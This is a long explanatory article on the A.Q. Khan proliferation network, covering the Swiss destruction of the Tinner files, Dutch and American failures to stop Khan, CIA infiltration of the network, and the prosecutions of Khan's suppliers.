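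In August the police let Müller read the enrichment papers but not copy them. Officials had removed the bomb designs, so he could see only pages describing what was missing. *Ausgewählte Beiträge zur Schweizer Politik* (Ackermann, Bühlmann and Hirter, 2025) reports that the Federal Supreme Court rejected a complaint seeking unrestricted access in early 2010.

The cabinet kept the copies until the judgments against the Tinners became final. Swissinfo's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files* reports that officials then destroyed the 58 pages and nearly all the other sensitive copies under IAEA supervision, keeping only a few enrichment papers that the agency had asked for. The government announced this on 26 March 2013, according to *Fall Tinner*, the Swiss Parliament's list of documents on the case.

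### Did Switzerland have to destroy the papers?

The justice ministry (EJPD) set out the cabinet's case in *Fall Tinner*, a press release of 10 July 2009. It warned that if the designs fell into the wrong hands, people could use them to build weapons that might endanger millions of lives. It argued that the NPT barred Switzerland from possessing such papers and that the IAEA had recommended destroying them. Descriptions in place of the missing pages would let the courts judge their significance. The ministry had also argued that the only other option was to give the papers to a nuclear power, and that destroying them independently better protected Swiss sovereignty.

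The delegation rejected nearly all of this. One of its members, Hansruedi Stadler, said in Swissinfo's *Planned shredding of nuclear papers "illegal"*, "There is no international obligation to destroy the documents."

The IAEA's letter of 10 June 2009 supports the delegation's position on the treaty. The agency wrote that possessing documents about nuclear weapons was in principle incompatible with the duties of a country without such weapons, but that the purpose mattered, and Switzerland had obtained these documents for a criminal case. It said that access had to be limited to people who needed it, and that once the case was over there would be no reason to keep the papers and destroying them would be safest. The ministry cited the advice to destroy the papers but left out the condition that the case should end first.

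The agency also wrote that international law did not forbid Switzerland from possessing the enrichment papers. Private citizens could also own them under Swiss law, which controlled such documents only when they crossed the border. The delegation thought it absurd that the cabinet would not let a magistrate keep papers that any Swiss company could legally own.

The delegation argued that a sovereign state should be able to guard fewer than a hundred pages. It also saw no emergency, because the cabinet had not considered the risk from the designs until sixteen months after the justice ministry learned of them, and in 2009 it took another half year to decide about the copies. The delegation concluded that the order failed both requirements for an emergency order, which must be urgent and proportionate.

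The cabinet insisted that it had acted lawfully. In a statement of 17 June (EJPD, *Fall Tinner*, 2009), it accepted that it should use emergency powers sparingly but maintained that parliamentary oversight did not include a right to take part in its decisions.

The delegation has the better argument, especially since the cabinet kept the designs for almost four more years. But the forgotten folders somewhat weaken its case that the designs could be stored safely. They had been in a locked room with an alarm, and for two and a half years nobody remembered that they contained bomb designs. A trial could also have exposed the designs to defendants, lawyers and court staff. The court could have reduced that risk by keeping the papers in a locked room, listing everyone who read them and banning copying, but the cabinet never discussed such arrangements with the judges.

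### The evidence of American pressure

The American government clearly put pressure on Switzerland, but it is less clear what it wanted. According to the delegation's summary of its January 2009 report, the United States suggested that Switzerland give the bomb designs to a recognised nuclear power, with Swiss authorities keeping access to them for the prosecution. The cabinet never considered this suggestion, which could have allowed the designs to leave Switzerland without being lost as evidence.

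The pressure to protect the CIA is better documented. On 9 August 2007 Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, called the Swiss foreign minister, Micheline Calmy-Rey. According to Neue Zürcher Zeitung, Rice told her that a public trial would undermine efforts to break up Khan's network and damage relations with Switzerland. Rice also complained that the Swiss had ignored years of warnings about the Tinners. Calmy-Rey's officials found a memo from March 1979 recording an American request to stop Swiss companies from supplying Pakistan. A week after the call, Calmy-Rey advised against prosecuting the agents.

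Calmy-Rey told the newspaper that she only faintly remembered the call and that her own ministry's report had mattered much more. But the report confirmed the American complaint, so it may have made the pressure more effective. Blocher mainly objected that the newspaper's account neglected the IAEA, which he said had cooperated fully once the cabinet had decided.

Folder 10, which held papers on the Tinners' work with American intelligence, caused further suspicion. In July 2009 the cabinet's office issued a correction that added the folder to the papers due for destruction. It soon issued a second correction, under which the government would withhold the folder from the criminal case but not destroy it. The ministry then announced that it was not going to destroy any intelligence documents, which was true after the second correction. Müller never saw the folder, but the delegation's vice-president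 did, though only after police officials had tried to make him get the minister's permission.

Most outside observers believed the United States had influenced the destruction. Claude Janiak, who led the delegation, said the government had acted under pressure but did not elaborate, according to Swissinfo's *Cabinet slammed in nuclear secrets case*. In 2012 the Institute for Science and International Security's *Closing the Tinners Swiss Criminal Case* also blamed American pressure, but said the cabinet had been unwilling to give the records to Washington.

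The best explanation is probably that American officials wanted to end the case and protect their agents, and Blocher chose destruction to satisfy them without handing over the files. This does not fully explain why the cabinet also burned evidence that had nothing to do with bombs. The delegation said that nobody had separated the sensitive papers from the rest in time. That may be true, but destroying everything also removed any trace of the CIA in the seized files, so the cabinet had little reason to wait for them to be sorted.

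### What the destruction achieved and what it cost

Destroying the Swiss files removed one possible source of a leak, but how much this reduced the overall risk depends on the other copies. As an invented example, suppose that the guarded Swiss set had a 1 percent chance of leaking over some period and that four smugglers each had a copy with a 10 percent chance. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one leak would be 35.0 percent with the Swiss set and 34.4 percent without it. The result would be similar whenever the other copies were less well guarded. Destroying the files also had no effect on copies that had already reached a buyer.

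To reduce the larger risk, investigators had to find out who else had the designs, and the Tinners' computers were among the best places to start. A hard disk can show when someone saved a file, and old emails can show who sent it. Investigators could also have compared the files with those reportedly found in Bangkok and elsewhere to work out which copy came first. The 39 folders of paper copies preserved the content of some documents but lacked most of this evidence.

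American intelligence may have lost much less. It possibly had its own copy from 2003, and Albright expected that the United States had received at least part of the files before the Swiss destroyed them. IAEA experts had also studied the designs. The destruction did more harm to the Swiss courts and to anyone trying to check governments' statements about the network. It also helped Khan, who claimed that the destroyed papers would have gone "a long way" towards proving that he had not sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. His claim was unlikely to be true, but the Swiss could no longer produce the full files to refute it.

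The prosecution continued, but the loss of evidence had weakened it. Albright warned in 2008 that defence lawyers could claim the missing papers would have proved their clients innocent. In September 2012 the Federal Criminal Court accepted a plea bargain that required no further time in prison. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the court accepted it because, without essential evidence, an ordinary trial was likely to end in dismissals or acquittals.

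The plea bargain also meant there was no full trial at which prosecutors could question the Tinners about where the designs had gone. The Tinners might have refused to answer, since Albright wrote in 2008 that they would not tell the Swiss authorities where the designs were. But with the complete files, prosecutors would have had more evidence to confront them with, and could have offered shorter sentences in return for the names of others who had copies.

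## What Western governments knew and why they did not stop Khan

Dutch officials suspected Khan in 1975, and by the end of 1978 the American and British governments knew that Pakistan was buying parts for a centrifuge plant. They learned only much later that Khan was selling as well. Until then, they were deciding how much they would give up to keep Pakistan alone from getting a bomb.

### The Netherlands, 1975

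By October 1975 Dutch officials had noticed Khan's suspicious questions at a trade show and knew that Pakistan wanted inverters. They could have questioned him or searched his home. In 2006 the justice minister, Piet Hein Donner, told the lower house of parliament that a security official at the economics ministry instead had Khan removed from centrifuge work, and that a limited inquiry found no reason to do more. Donner said prosecutors needed hard evidence of a crime, which began to appear only in 1979, when Pakistan's enrichment project came to light.

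Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister in 1975, gave another reason in August 2005, when he said on Dutch radio that the CIA had asked the Netherlands not to hold Khan. According to Dawn, he summed up the American position as "Let him go, we will follow him and get more information". Expatica's *CIA asked us to let nuclear spy go* (2005) adds that Lubbers had discussed the case with American officials, who suggested that blocking Khan's access to URENCO would be enough.

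Lubbers was in a good position to know, because his ministry was responsible for requesting security checks on the centrifuge project and one of its officials had Khan moved. The move also matches the advice that Lubbers attributed to the Americans, though a cautious Dutch official could have thought of it without them.

But nobody has produced a document that confirms the request, and other ministers disputed it. Donner said that in the interview transcript Lubbers only speculated that foreign services might have interfered. Donner also doubted that they would have approached an economics minister. The interior minister, Johan Remkes, said the Dutch security service knew of no such request. He did not deny that the service had been in touch with foreign services about Khan, but would not say whether the CIA was one of them. In Washington, a State Department spokesman declined to discuss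 events "long in the past", according to Dawn's *US plays down A.Q. Khan report*.

A bigger problem for Lubbers's claim is how little American analysts knew. If the CIA had let Khan go in order to follow him, it should soon have learned about Pakistan's centrifuges. According to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010), the CIA and the State Department did not discover the project until 1978. In an intelligence estimate dated 18 December 1975, three days after Khan left the Netherlands, analysts assumed that a Pakistani bomb would use plutonium.

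The BBC journalist Corera (2006), in *Shopping for Bombs*, reports a suspicion that Dutch agencies and the CIA were both watching Khan but never thought him worth stopping. Few people then believed that a developing country could master enrichment. This explanation is simpler than the other possibilities, which are that the officers watching Khan may have kept their information from the analysts or lost track of him once he was home. Lubbers may well have talked to the Americans about Khan, but there is too little evidence to conclude that a CIA request was the reason he was not stopped.

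### American aid and the war in Afghanistan

By January 1979 American intelligence judged that Pakistan might soon have all the essential components for a centrifuge plant and could test a bomb made with highly enriched uranium by 1983, or more likely 1984. That July, eight years before the network's offer to Iran, CIA analysts speculated that Pakistan might share nuclear technology with Libya, Saudi Arabia or Iraq.

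The Carter administration could withhold aid as well as send démarches to supplier governments. The Symington amendment, passed in 1976, prohibited aid to countries outside the NPT that started enriching uranium for weapons. The administration cut off aid to Pakistan in April 1979. American allies were reluctant to do anything similar. In November Gerard Smith, Carter's special ambassador on non-proliferation, found "little enthusiasm" for the American position among British, French, Dutch and West German officials.

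The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan the following month, and Washington needed Pakistan to get weapons to the Afghan resistance. Carter offered Zia $400 million in aid, which Zia dismissed as "peanuts". In 1981 the Reagan administration persuaded Congress to waive the Symington amendment for Pakistan, according to the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013). The waiver lasted until September 1987. The Congressional Research Service puts American military and economic aid to Pakistan in those years at about $600 million a year.

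American agencies kept watching Pakistan's purchases and detected an increase in secret buying. In July 1982, Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to see Zia. Walters told him that Washington had "incontrovertible intelligence" about what Pakistani representatives were doing, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. But Reagan's warnings that year threatened to end aid only if Pakistan took steps such as assembling or testing a bomb, so Khan could keep buying parts and enriching uranium without triggering a cutoff.

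### Nazir Vaid and the five percent limit

In July 1984 American customs agents arrested Nazir Ahmed Vaid, a Pakistani, at Houston airport. He had been trying to buy 50 krytrons, fast electronic switches that can trigger a nuclear weapon, and smuggle them out of the country. The case ended in a plea bargain and Vaid's deportation (Burr, 2015, *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985*).

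Government lawyers in Houston had documents linking Vaid to an official of the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission but did not see their importance. The State Department's intelligence bureau had asked other agencies to tell prosecutors about his connection with Khan's laboratory, but later did not know whether anyone had.

The journalist Seymour Hersh suspected that the State Department had deliberately played the case down. Its lawyers denied this, and had drafted a request to the Justice Department for vigorous enforcement. Arch Turrentine, a senior official at ACDA, the American arms control agency, reviewed the affair in February 1985. He blamed poor communication and mistakes by the Justice Department, but also thought some State Department officials "may have been reluctant to push too hard" for fear of upsetting Pakistan. His account suggests neglect more than a cover-up. Still, he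 worried that the light penalty had made Washington look relaxed about Pakistan's bomb and would make it harder to persuade other suppliers to prosecute.

While Vaid awaited trial, the administration debated how to limit Pakistan's enrichment. Officials wanted Zia to promise in writing that Pakistan would not enrich uranium above five percent uranium-235, the level of reactor fuel. Kenneth Adelman, ACDA's director, wanted Reagan to say plainly that breaking the limit would end American aid. In his letter of 12 September 1984, Reagan wrote that higher enrichment would have "the same significance" as other steps he had warned against, but he made no explicit threat.

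Zia did not mention the limit in his reply. On 5 March 1985, eight days after Hersh's article on Vaid appeared in the New York Times, the administration told Congress that it planned to supply Pakistan with 500 air-defence missiles.

Officials who opposed threatening to cut aid had a serious argument, because CIA analysts believed that a cutoff would lead Zia to reduce his support for the Afghan resistance and speed up his work on the bomb. Sanctions could have damaged the war effort without slowing Khan down. But the same analysts thought that losing American aid could drive Zia from power, so he had good reason to fear a credible threat. Reagan could have tested whether Zia would respond to such a threat, but he did not make one.

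In August 1985, Congress tried to force the administration to act. The Solarz amendment required it to end aid to any country that illegally tried to obtain American goods that would contribute significantly to a bomb, though the president could waive this requirement on grounds of national security. The Pressler amendment, passed the same year, required the president to certify annually that Pakistan had no nuclear device.

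### The dropped Dutch case, 1986

By the mid-1980s the Dutch had more evidence against Khan than in 1975. A court had convicted him in his absence in 1983, but appeal judges annulled the verdict because the summons had gone to the wrong address. Prosecutors could have corrected the mistake and tried him again, but they closed the case in 1986.

Lubbers, by then prime minister, said he had raised the matter with the Americans again. By his account, the CIA had watched Khan for ten years without an obvious breakthrough and still did not want the Dutch to act. The Netherlands was debating whether to accept American medium-range missiles, and he thought Washington had "the final word" on prosecuting Khan.

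Donner gave a different explanation. Khan was in Pakistan, which would not extradite him, and the Netherlands had no extradition treaties with the other countries where he stayed, so a new trial would probably have led to another conviction in his absence or another summons sent to the wrong place. According to Kernenergie in Nederland, prosecutors had already decided not to seek an arrest warrant in 1981 because they could not get Khan extradited. They could have reached the same conclusion five years later without an American request.

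Lubbers's remark about Washington also describes what he thought rather than an instruction from the CIA. During the 2006 debate, Blom, a Labour member, cited press reports that Lubbers had heard nothing from the CIA and had assumed he need not have Khan prosecuted. The court file might have helped settle the question, but it has disappeared. Donner thought officials had probably destroyed it under the normal rules, although they had kept no record of doing so. He added that a criminal file was the least likely place to find traces of a foreign intelligence service.

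This part of Lubbers's claim is easier to believe than the part about 1975, because it requires only that a prime minister deferred to an important ally. But the practical obstacles were enough to explain the decision. Khan's later visits weaken Donner's explanation. A Socialist member, Van Velzen, told parliament that Khan had returned several times, sometimes with permission, and asked why nobody had reopened the case then. VPRO's *Rol Nederland bij ontwikkeling atoombom Midden-Oosten* mentions a visit in 1992 against the government's wishes.

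### The Pervez case and Richard Barlow

In July 1987 American agents arrested Arshed Pervez, a Pakistani who was trying to buy high-strength steel suitable for centrifuges and beryllium, a metal used in nuclear weapons. He had tried to bribe a customs official for an export licence. His associate Inam ul-Haq, a retired brigadier and an important buyer for Khan, slipped out of the United States just before agents could arrest him.

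This was the first real test of the Solarz amendment. Adelman wanted to cut off aid and offer Pakistan a waiver only if it stopped its illegal purchases and accepted a verifiable halt to enrichment above five percent. State Department officials warned against a "hasty reaction" because talks with Moscow about Afghanistan were at a critical stage, and they feared that a dispute with Pakistan would make the Soviets less willing to settle.

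James Leach, a Republican congressman, argued that the law's complete cut-off of aid was so drastic that a president would almost inevitably waive it. He suggested smaller penalties, such as a partial reduction in aid. Leach had a good point, because a modest penalty would have been easier to impose during a war and could have grown with each new offence.

In August Michael Armacost, a senior State Department official, told Zia in Islamabad that Pakistan had enriched uranium to more than 90 percent at Kahuta, despite its promise to stay below 5 percent. Zia laughed off the charge and said the Americans would have to accept his word. He also denied that Pervez had any connection with his government.

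The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed with Zia. Its director, Abramowitz, wrote on 29 December 1987 that the purchasing network "could not exist without the umbrella of government approval, protection, and funding" (*Pakistan—Pervez Case and Solarz Amendment*). A court found Pervez guilty, but Reagan continued aid to Pakistan on grounds of national security.

Richard Barlow, then a CIA analyst, helped to set up the undercover operation. According to Dawn, he says people at the State Department actively helped Pakistan's buyers by tipping off the targets of sealed arrest warrants and illegally approving export licences for restricted goods.

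Some evidence is consistent with a tip-off. Inam escaped at the last minute, and Armacost told Zia that the department had alerted Pakistan to "an issue here that needed to be addressed urgently". Zia replied that he understood "the idea of warning". But in the same conversation Armacost said the department had tried and failed to get information about the customs investigation. If so, its alerts may have been general demands that Pakistan stop illegal buying. Barlow's claim is plausible but unproven, and his allegation about the licences is harder to check.

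The Soviet army left Afghanistan in February 1989. In October 1990 President George H. W. Bush declined to certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device, which ended most American aid under the Pressler amendment. Corera reports that many in Congress felt the administration had lied to them in previous years by certifying that Pakistan had no bomb when it fairly obviously did. The timing supports their view, since Pakistan had had enough HEU for a bomb since the mid-1980s, but Washington enforced the law only once it no longer needed Pakistan for the war.

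### Losing track of Khan in the 1990s

Corera thinks intelligence agencies partly lost sight of Khan in the 1990s, while his sales were increasing. He blames European governments in particular, because most of the traders were Europeans whose phones and order books the authorities were monitoring. One trader told Corera he knew the authorities were watching every deal he did with Khan. They could have noticed that goods were also going to countries other than Pakistan.

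Detecting the network's sales to Iran would have been harder than it looks in retrospect. The traders had spent years buying for Pakistan, and an order for Iran could involve the same parts, companies and route through Dubai. An investigator who already believed that Khan was buying for KRL had little reason to ask where each shipment went next. But European governments had evidence against some of the traders for supplying Pakistan, and could have done more to shut them down for that alone.

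### Inside the network

Lawler, who led the CIA's operation against Khan, began running counter-proliferation work in Europe in the mid-1990s. In his 2025 interview, reported by Rediff, he said his teams had set up front companies that looked like ordinary suppliers of sensitive equipment and waited for buyers to approach them. Khan had used the same method. No more than ten people at CIA headquarters worked on the project, with help from officers abroad.

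The agency also recruited people who already worked for Khan. WHYY's *Peddling armageddon* relays an account from Douglas Frantz, who wrote *Fallout* with Catherine Collins, of how an agent code-named Mad Dog won over a Swiss machinist with drinks, dinners and blackmail. Lawler has said that Mad Dog was his nickname. The machinist was almost certainly Urs Tinner, who set up the machines at SCOPE, the Malaysian factory that made parts for Libya. His brother Marco had agreed to cooperate by June 2003, if the Swiss parliamentary account is right.

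An informant at SCOPE would have known exactly which parts the factory was making, but he was also helping to make them. Lawler openly accepted this kind of trade-off, saying that to defeat proliferators, "you need to become a proliferator". His answer to the danger was sabotage. He said the CIA had used technical methods, developed with American national laboratories, to disrupt centrifuge programmes while it gathered intelligence.

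ANI's report of the interview does not specify a faulty part, a customer or a date, so the damage from the sabotage is hard to assess. From 1996, Iran complained to the network about bad parts, and Lawler was already working against Iran's programme by then. Sabotage may have caused the faults, but Khan was selling Iran surplus from old Pakistani machines, which would explain the complaints just as well.

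By about 2000 the CIA and Britain's MI6 had a reasonably good idea that Khan was supplying Libya, according to Corera. Lord Butler, who reviewed British intelligence on weapons of mass destruction in 2004, found that by April 2000 analysts had linked Khan to a customer they thought was Libya. He also found that the agencies had delayed shutting down the network so they could learn its full extent.

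American and British officials argued for some time about how to end Khan's sales. They considered blowing up plants in Malaysia but ruled it out. The attacks of September 2001 made them more dependent on Pakistan, and preparations for war in Iraq took much of their attention. Corera writes that the debate was stuck until Libya decided to give up its nuclear programme, which he calls a lucky break. CIA and MI6 officers then had to inspect the programme secretly, without alerting Khan's suppliers.

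### The case for waiting

George Tenet, who directed the CIA from 1997 to 2004, told Lawler that the operation would rank among "the most spectacular intelligence accomplishments in the history of the CIA", in a note quoted by the University of Texas's Intelligence Studies Project (2022). His deputy, John McLaughlin, called it the nearest thing he had seen to a perfect intelligence operation, though both men were judging their own agency. Frantz agrees that the CIA did a brilliant job of getting inside the network, but argues that it then watched for four years while the sales continued because it was addicted to information rather than action.

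Waiting made sense if the network could have survived action against only part of it, and events in 2001 suggest that it could. Pakistan forced Khan out of KRL that March, but Tahir offered SCOPE its contract later that year and deliveries to Libya continued. Removing Khan from his laboratory had not stopped the business, so the agencies needed to know who else was running it.

The intelligence agencies also had informants to protect. Only a few people knew about each shipment, so a seizure could have exposed whoever had reported it. Exposure could have put the informant in danger, and losing a source in 2000 might have left the agencies unable to see what Khan was sending to other customers.

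The need for proof is a weaker justification. Khan was a national hero, and Musharraf could not easily arrest him on the word of a foreign intelligence agency. In autumn 2003 Tenet met Musharraf in a New York hotel room and showed him what Lawler called "absolutely incontrovertible evidence". Some of the best material may have been new, since the CIA had searched Marco Tinner's house that June. Still, Walters had used almost the same phrase to Zia in 1982. Pakistan kept buying after that, and Zia had little to fear from the evidence as long as American aid continued.

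Musharraf did not act at once either. Khan's career ended only after Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, telephoned Musharraf in late January 2004. By then Libya had made the sales public, so Musharraf could no longer deal with Khan quietly. The Americans may have accepted the delay to protect the secret talks with Libya. But public exposure seems to have done at least as much as private proof to make Musharraf act.

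### Which sales followed each missed chance

Frantz's argument depends on what governments could have prevented. More sales followed the earlier missed chances, but it is harder to show that acting on those chances would have stopped the sales.

| Missed chance | What followed | Would acting have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Holding Khan in the Netherlands, 1975 | Pakistan's enrichment plant and all the sales | Possibly, but Pakistan had already begun buying parts |
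| Retrying Khan, 1986 | The known deliveries to Iran and Libya, and most of those to North Korea | Unlikely while he stayed in Pakistan |
| Cutting off aid, 1987 | Much the same deliveries | Doubtful, since sales continued after aid stopped in 1990 |
| Closing the network, 2000 | Most of Libya's order, the bomb documents and the copying of designs onto disks | Probably, if governments had stopped the traders as well as Khan |

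A second Dutch conviction might have done more to keep Khan out of the Netherlands than to put him in prison, because he probably would not have visited in 1992 if a sentence had been waiting for him. An arrest during that visit could have prevented a great deal of proliferation, since the second Iranian deal, Libya's first complete centrifuges and the main deliveries to North Korea all came later.

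Even imprisoning Khan might not have stopped the first sale to Iran. Corera reports that Iran paid about $3 million in 1987 and that Khan, who did not attend the meeting, received less than a quarter of it. European businessmen seem to have driven the deal, so prosecuting them for what they had sold to Pakistan might have achieved more than convicting Khan. Corera thinks that breaking up the buying network in the 1980s could have kept it from becoming a selling network. This seems the most plausible way governments could have prevented the sales to Iran.

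Cutting aid looks less promising. Pakistan lost most American aid in 1990, and the sales to Iran, Libya and North Korea grew over the next decade. Sanctions may even have made North Korea's missiles more attractive, because Pakistan was short of money and could offer centrifuges instead of cash. A threat in 1984 or 1987, when Zia still had the aid to lose, might have worked better than cutting it off after the war. Washington would still have had to ask him to control Khan's suppliers as well as limit enrichment at Kahuta.

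The choice to wait after 2000 is easier to judge. The delay mainly affected Libya, which later gave up its equipment without having enriched any uranium. It cannot explain Iran's programme, since Iran's last known contact with the network was in 1999, and by one Pakistani official's account North Korea had placed its orders by 2000. In hindsight, waiting did less harm than Frantz's criticism might suggest. But the agencies could not have known in 2000 that Libya would disarm, and they were taking a large risk with a plant that could have made enough HEU for several bombs a year.

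The copied designs were a more lasting problem. Corera says members of the network began putting centrifuge designs onto CDs in Dubai in 2002, and nobody knows where all the copies went. Libya received its bomb documents at about the same time. Governments could remove centrifuges from Libya, but they could not be sure they had recovered every copy of a file. Closing the network in 2001 might have prevented much of this copying.

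Waiting also did not reveal the whole network to the agencies. They overheard the traders discussing another customer, whom they never identified. When they intercepted the cargo ship BBC China in October 2003, at least one container of centrifuge parts still reached Libya.

By the end of 2002, Western governments could have compromised by intercepting a shipment, which, unlike stopping Khan, did not require Musharraf's help. SCOPE sent its first parts to Dubai in December 2002, ten months before the seizure. Intercepting that first consignment might have exposed an informant, and some suppliers would have escaped. But it would have stopped some of the parts that inspectors later found in Libya's stores, and shown Libya earlier that it could no longer buy in secret.

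## How Khan and his suppliers were punished

Khan never went to prison for what he stole or sold. An Amsterdam court sentenced him in his absence to four years in 1983. Appeal judges annulled the verdict two years later because the summons was faulty, without deciding whether he was guilty, and prosecutors did not try him again. According to Breivik and Toft, Khan presented the annulment as proof of his innocence, and in 1993 he told a Financial Times journalist that the Dutch had withdrawn the accusation in a letter to his lawyer.

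Some years after sentencing Khan, the judge, Anita Leeser, asked to see the court file and found that it was no longer in the archive. In September 2005, a month after Lubbers said that the CIA had protected Khan, she told Dutch television that she now thought somebody had lost the file on purpose, Dawn reported. She based her suspicion on what Lubbers had said, not on evidence she had found. Donner's explanation, that the file was destroyed as a matter of routine, would account for its absence equally well.

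### Confession, pardon and house arrest

Khan confessed on Pakistani television on 4 February 2004 and took full responsibility. He also reportedly signed a 12-page confession, which the government did not publish. Musharraf conditionally pardoned him within a day of the broadcast and confined him to his house in Islamabad. Khan kept the money and property he had accumulated. Investigators questioned between 11 and 25 employees of his laboratory and held most of them for some weeks, but Pakistan prosecuted none of them.

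A trial would have been risky for the government because Khan could have used it to accuse generals in public. In October 2006 his daughter Dina said that relatives abroad had his written account of events and would release it only if he was killed or disappeared.

Pakistan never let the IAEA or the United States question Khan directly. The agency could submit written questions, and Pakistani officials passed back what they said were his answers. Some questions reportedly went unanswered, and foreign investigators could not tell whether the answers they received were complete or even his. The officials argued that interviewing someone so close to the weapons programme would endanger national security. That was a reasonable objection to questions about Pakistan's own weapons, but not to questions about who had ordered centrifuges in Dubai.

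The Islamabad High Court ended Khan's house arrest in February 2009, after five years, but the authorities continued to restrict his movements. He never served his four-year Dutch sentence. He died in October 2021, aged 85.

### What happened to the suppliers

Breivik and Toft counted about fifteen people in eight countries who by early 2007 had been charged with breaking export-control laws. Penalties in the finished cases ranged from fines to a little over seven years in prison. The longest sentence went to Rainer Vollmerich, a German who had falsified end-user documents to ship nuclear goods to Pakistan through South Africa.

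The table covers the main intermediaries. The Swiss entries come from court judgments. Entries marked "early 2007" come from Breivik and Toft and give a case's status at that time, not its final outcome.

| Person | Country | Allegation | Outcome and time held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henk Slebos | Netherlands | Exporting dual-use goods to Pakistan | Convicted in December 2005: four months in prison and a large fine; he appealed |
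| Friedrich Tinner | Switzerland | Promoting the manufacture of nuclear weapons | Convicted in 2012 after a plea bargain: 24 months, suspended; held for about 5 months |
| Marco Tinner | Switzerland | The same, and forgery | Convicted in 2012 after a plea bargain: 41 months; held for about as long |
| Urs Tinner | Germany, Switzerland | Promoting the manufacture of nuclear weapons | Convicted in 2012 after a plea bargain: 50 months; held for about as long |
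| An engineer hired by Marco Tinner | Switzerland | Promoting the manufacture of nuclear weapons | **Acquitted** in 2014 |
| Gotthard Lerch | Germany | Helping to build a centrifuge plant for Libya | First trial abandoned; convicted in October 2008 in a shortened procedure |
| Gerhard Wisser | South Africa, Germany | Making centrifuge equipment for Libya | Released on bail; pleaded guilty in South Africa in 2007 |
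| Daniel Geiges, Wisser's employee | South Africa | Making centrifuge equipment for Libya | Awaiting trial, early 2007 |
| Johan Meyer | South Africa | Making centrifuge equipment for Libya | Charges dropped after six days in custody; became a prosecution witness |
| B. S. A. Tahir | Malaysia | Organising the network's orders and payments | Held for questioning from 2004; no charge reported |
| Peter Griffin | Britain, United Arab Emirates | Supplying machine tools | **Never charged**; both investigations ended without a prosecution |
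| Selim Alguadis | Turkey | Supplying electrical equipment | Under investigation, early 2007; faced up to 20 years if convicted |
| Gunas Jireh | Turkey | Supplying motors and castings | **Never charged**; died in 2004 before any investigation |

The judges in the Tinner case thought the agreed sentences were too short. In *Urteil vom 25. September 2012* (Bundesstrafgericht, 2012), the Swiss Federal Criminal Court wrote that each of the three men deserved about five years for the crimes they had admitted, and Friedrich clearly more, because he had the expertise and the long relationship with Khan. The parties had agreed on 24 months for him, the longest term the court could fully suspend, and on terms for his sons that would not send them back to prison. Friedrich was also fined 70,200 francs. The court counted each daily unit of a fine as a day in prison, so each man's total punishment was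 equivalent to about 50 months.

The court accepted a sentence reduction of up to a quarter because prosecutors said they would have considerable difficulty proving their case in an ordinary trial.

### Legal goods and guilty knowledge

Much of the trade was legal where it took place unless the seller knew its purpose. Griffin said he had been "selling all that could legally be sold" to Pakistan for two decades, but denied supplying the network's other customers. He also won damages from a London newspaper over a claim that Malaysia had found him guilty.

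Under Swiss law, a company that knowingly helped someone to make nuclear weapons broke the War Material Act even if its goods were on no control list, and its managers could face up to ten years in prison. If they had been reckless but had not intended to help, the maximum was twelve months. An exporter who only failed to report a suspicious sale committed a minor offence.

The Tinners therefore had good reason to say they had understood little. Marco said that his early shipments were not on the control list because they were not made of the specified materials. Friedrich said he had thought the work was for Pakistan. But he admitted that he had realised from Pakistan's nuclear tests in May 1998 that Khan's assurances of a peaceful purpose were false. This admission helped the judges reach their decision, because anyone who kept working for Khan after the tests at least accepted that he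 might be helping a weapons programme, even if he did not know whose it was.

It was less clear that Switzerland could punish acts in Dubai, Malaysia and Turkey. The law covered a Swiss citizen's acts abroad only if they violated an international agreement that bound Switzerland, and the NPT binds only governments. The judges acknowledged the difficulty but convicted the family. In a contested trial, defence lawyers could have argued that the law did not cover these acts.

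### Evidence that courts could not use

Intelligence services had much of the best evidence and were reluctant to share it. Breivik and Toft report that the United States did not respond to Swiss requests for information, and in 2012 the court was still complaining that American authorities had been unwilling to help. The Swiss cabinet also had the seized files destroyed, which eliminated every original disk and forensic copy. Bühlmann and Ackermann report in *Causa Tinner* that when Müller, the examining magistrate, finished his investigation in December 2010, he sharply criticized the cabinet for restricting access to what was left.

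Because the files were missing, prosecutors limited the charges to the period up to 18 June 2003, when by their account the Tinners began working with the Americans. (The newspaper account of the CIA's visit to Marco's house gives a date three days later.) Nobody could show whether the family had spent the following months supplying Libya or sabotaging its programme, so prosecutors assumed sabotage.

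That assumption also ruined the case against an engineer whom Marco had hired to design controls for a cascade of 64 centrifuges. Prosecutors apparently thought the engineer had lacked criminal intent until 18 June, when Marco told him about the Americans, so they charged him only for the work he did from 19 June to 11 September. But by then the Tinners were officially no longer committing a crime, so he could not be an accessory to one. A single judge acquitted him in *Urteil vom 12. November 2014* (Bundesstrafgericht, 2014). Swissinfo reported that he received 35,000 francs in compensation.

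His lawyer had also asked the judge at the outset to drop the case, arguing that the destroyed files included chat logs that could have cleared him. The judge refused because courts already treat a lack of evidence as favouring the defendant. The same rule would have helped the Tinners in an ordinary trial.

### Deals, delays and borders

Prosecutors made plea bargains partly because of these gaps, and some were more useful than others. South African prosecutors dropped the charges against Meyer, who led investigators to Wisser and agreed to testify. Wisser then pleaded guilty. The Tinners' deal came eight years into the investigation and produced little new information. At the hearing, they said almost nothing about where their money had gone.

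The family's help to the CIA did not earn them a lighter sentence. The judges could not tell how much the family had contributed to exposing Libya's programme, because the files on that cooperation were also gone. They also ruled that the help was not selfless, because the Americans had paid for it, and that secretly working for a foreign intelligence service was itself a crime in Switzerland. Although the cabinet had barred prosecutors from pursuing that crime, the judges still did not treat the work as a reason for leniency.

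Delay weakened the case. Most of the alleged conduct dated from before March 2002, and the court warned that more of it would pass the statute of limitations before a new trial could finish. A man linked to the Tinner case also lost a claim against the government because of a time limit. He had demanded 1.05 million francs for computers that the authorities had destroyed, but Switzerland's highest court found that his claim had expired in 2011, according to Pakistan Today's *Switzerland rejects man's $1m damages claim*.

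Much of the delay came from working across borders. Swiss investigators sent 22 requests for legal assistance to 17 countries. German prosecutors asked Liechtenstein, Switzerland, Malaysia and South Africa for help in the Lerch case and had received no answer by early 2007. That year they were also preparing to retry him because of procedural mistakes in the first trial.

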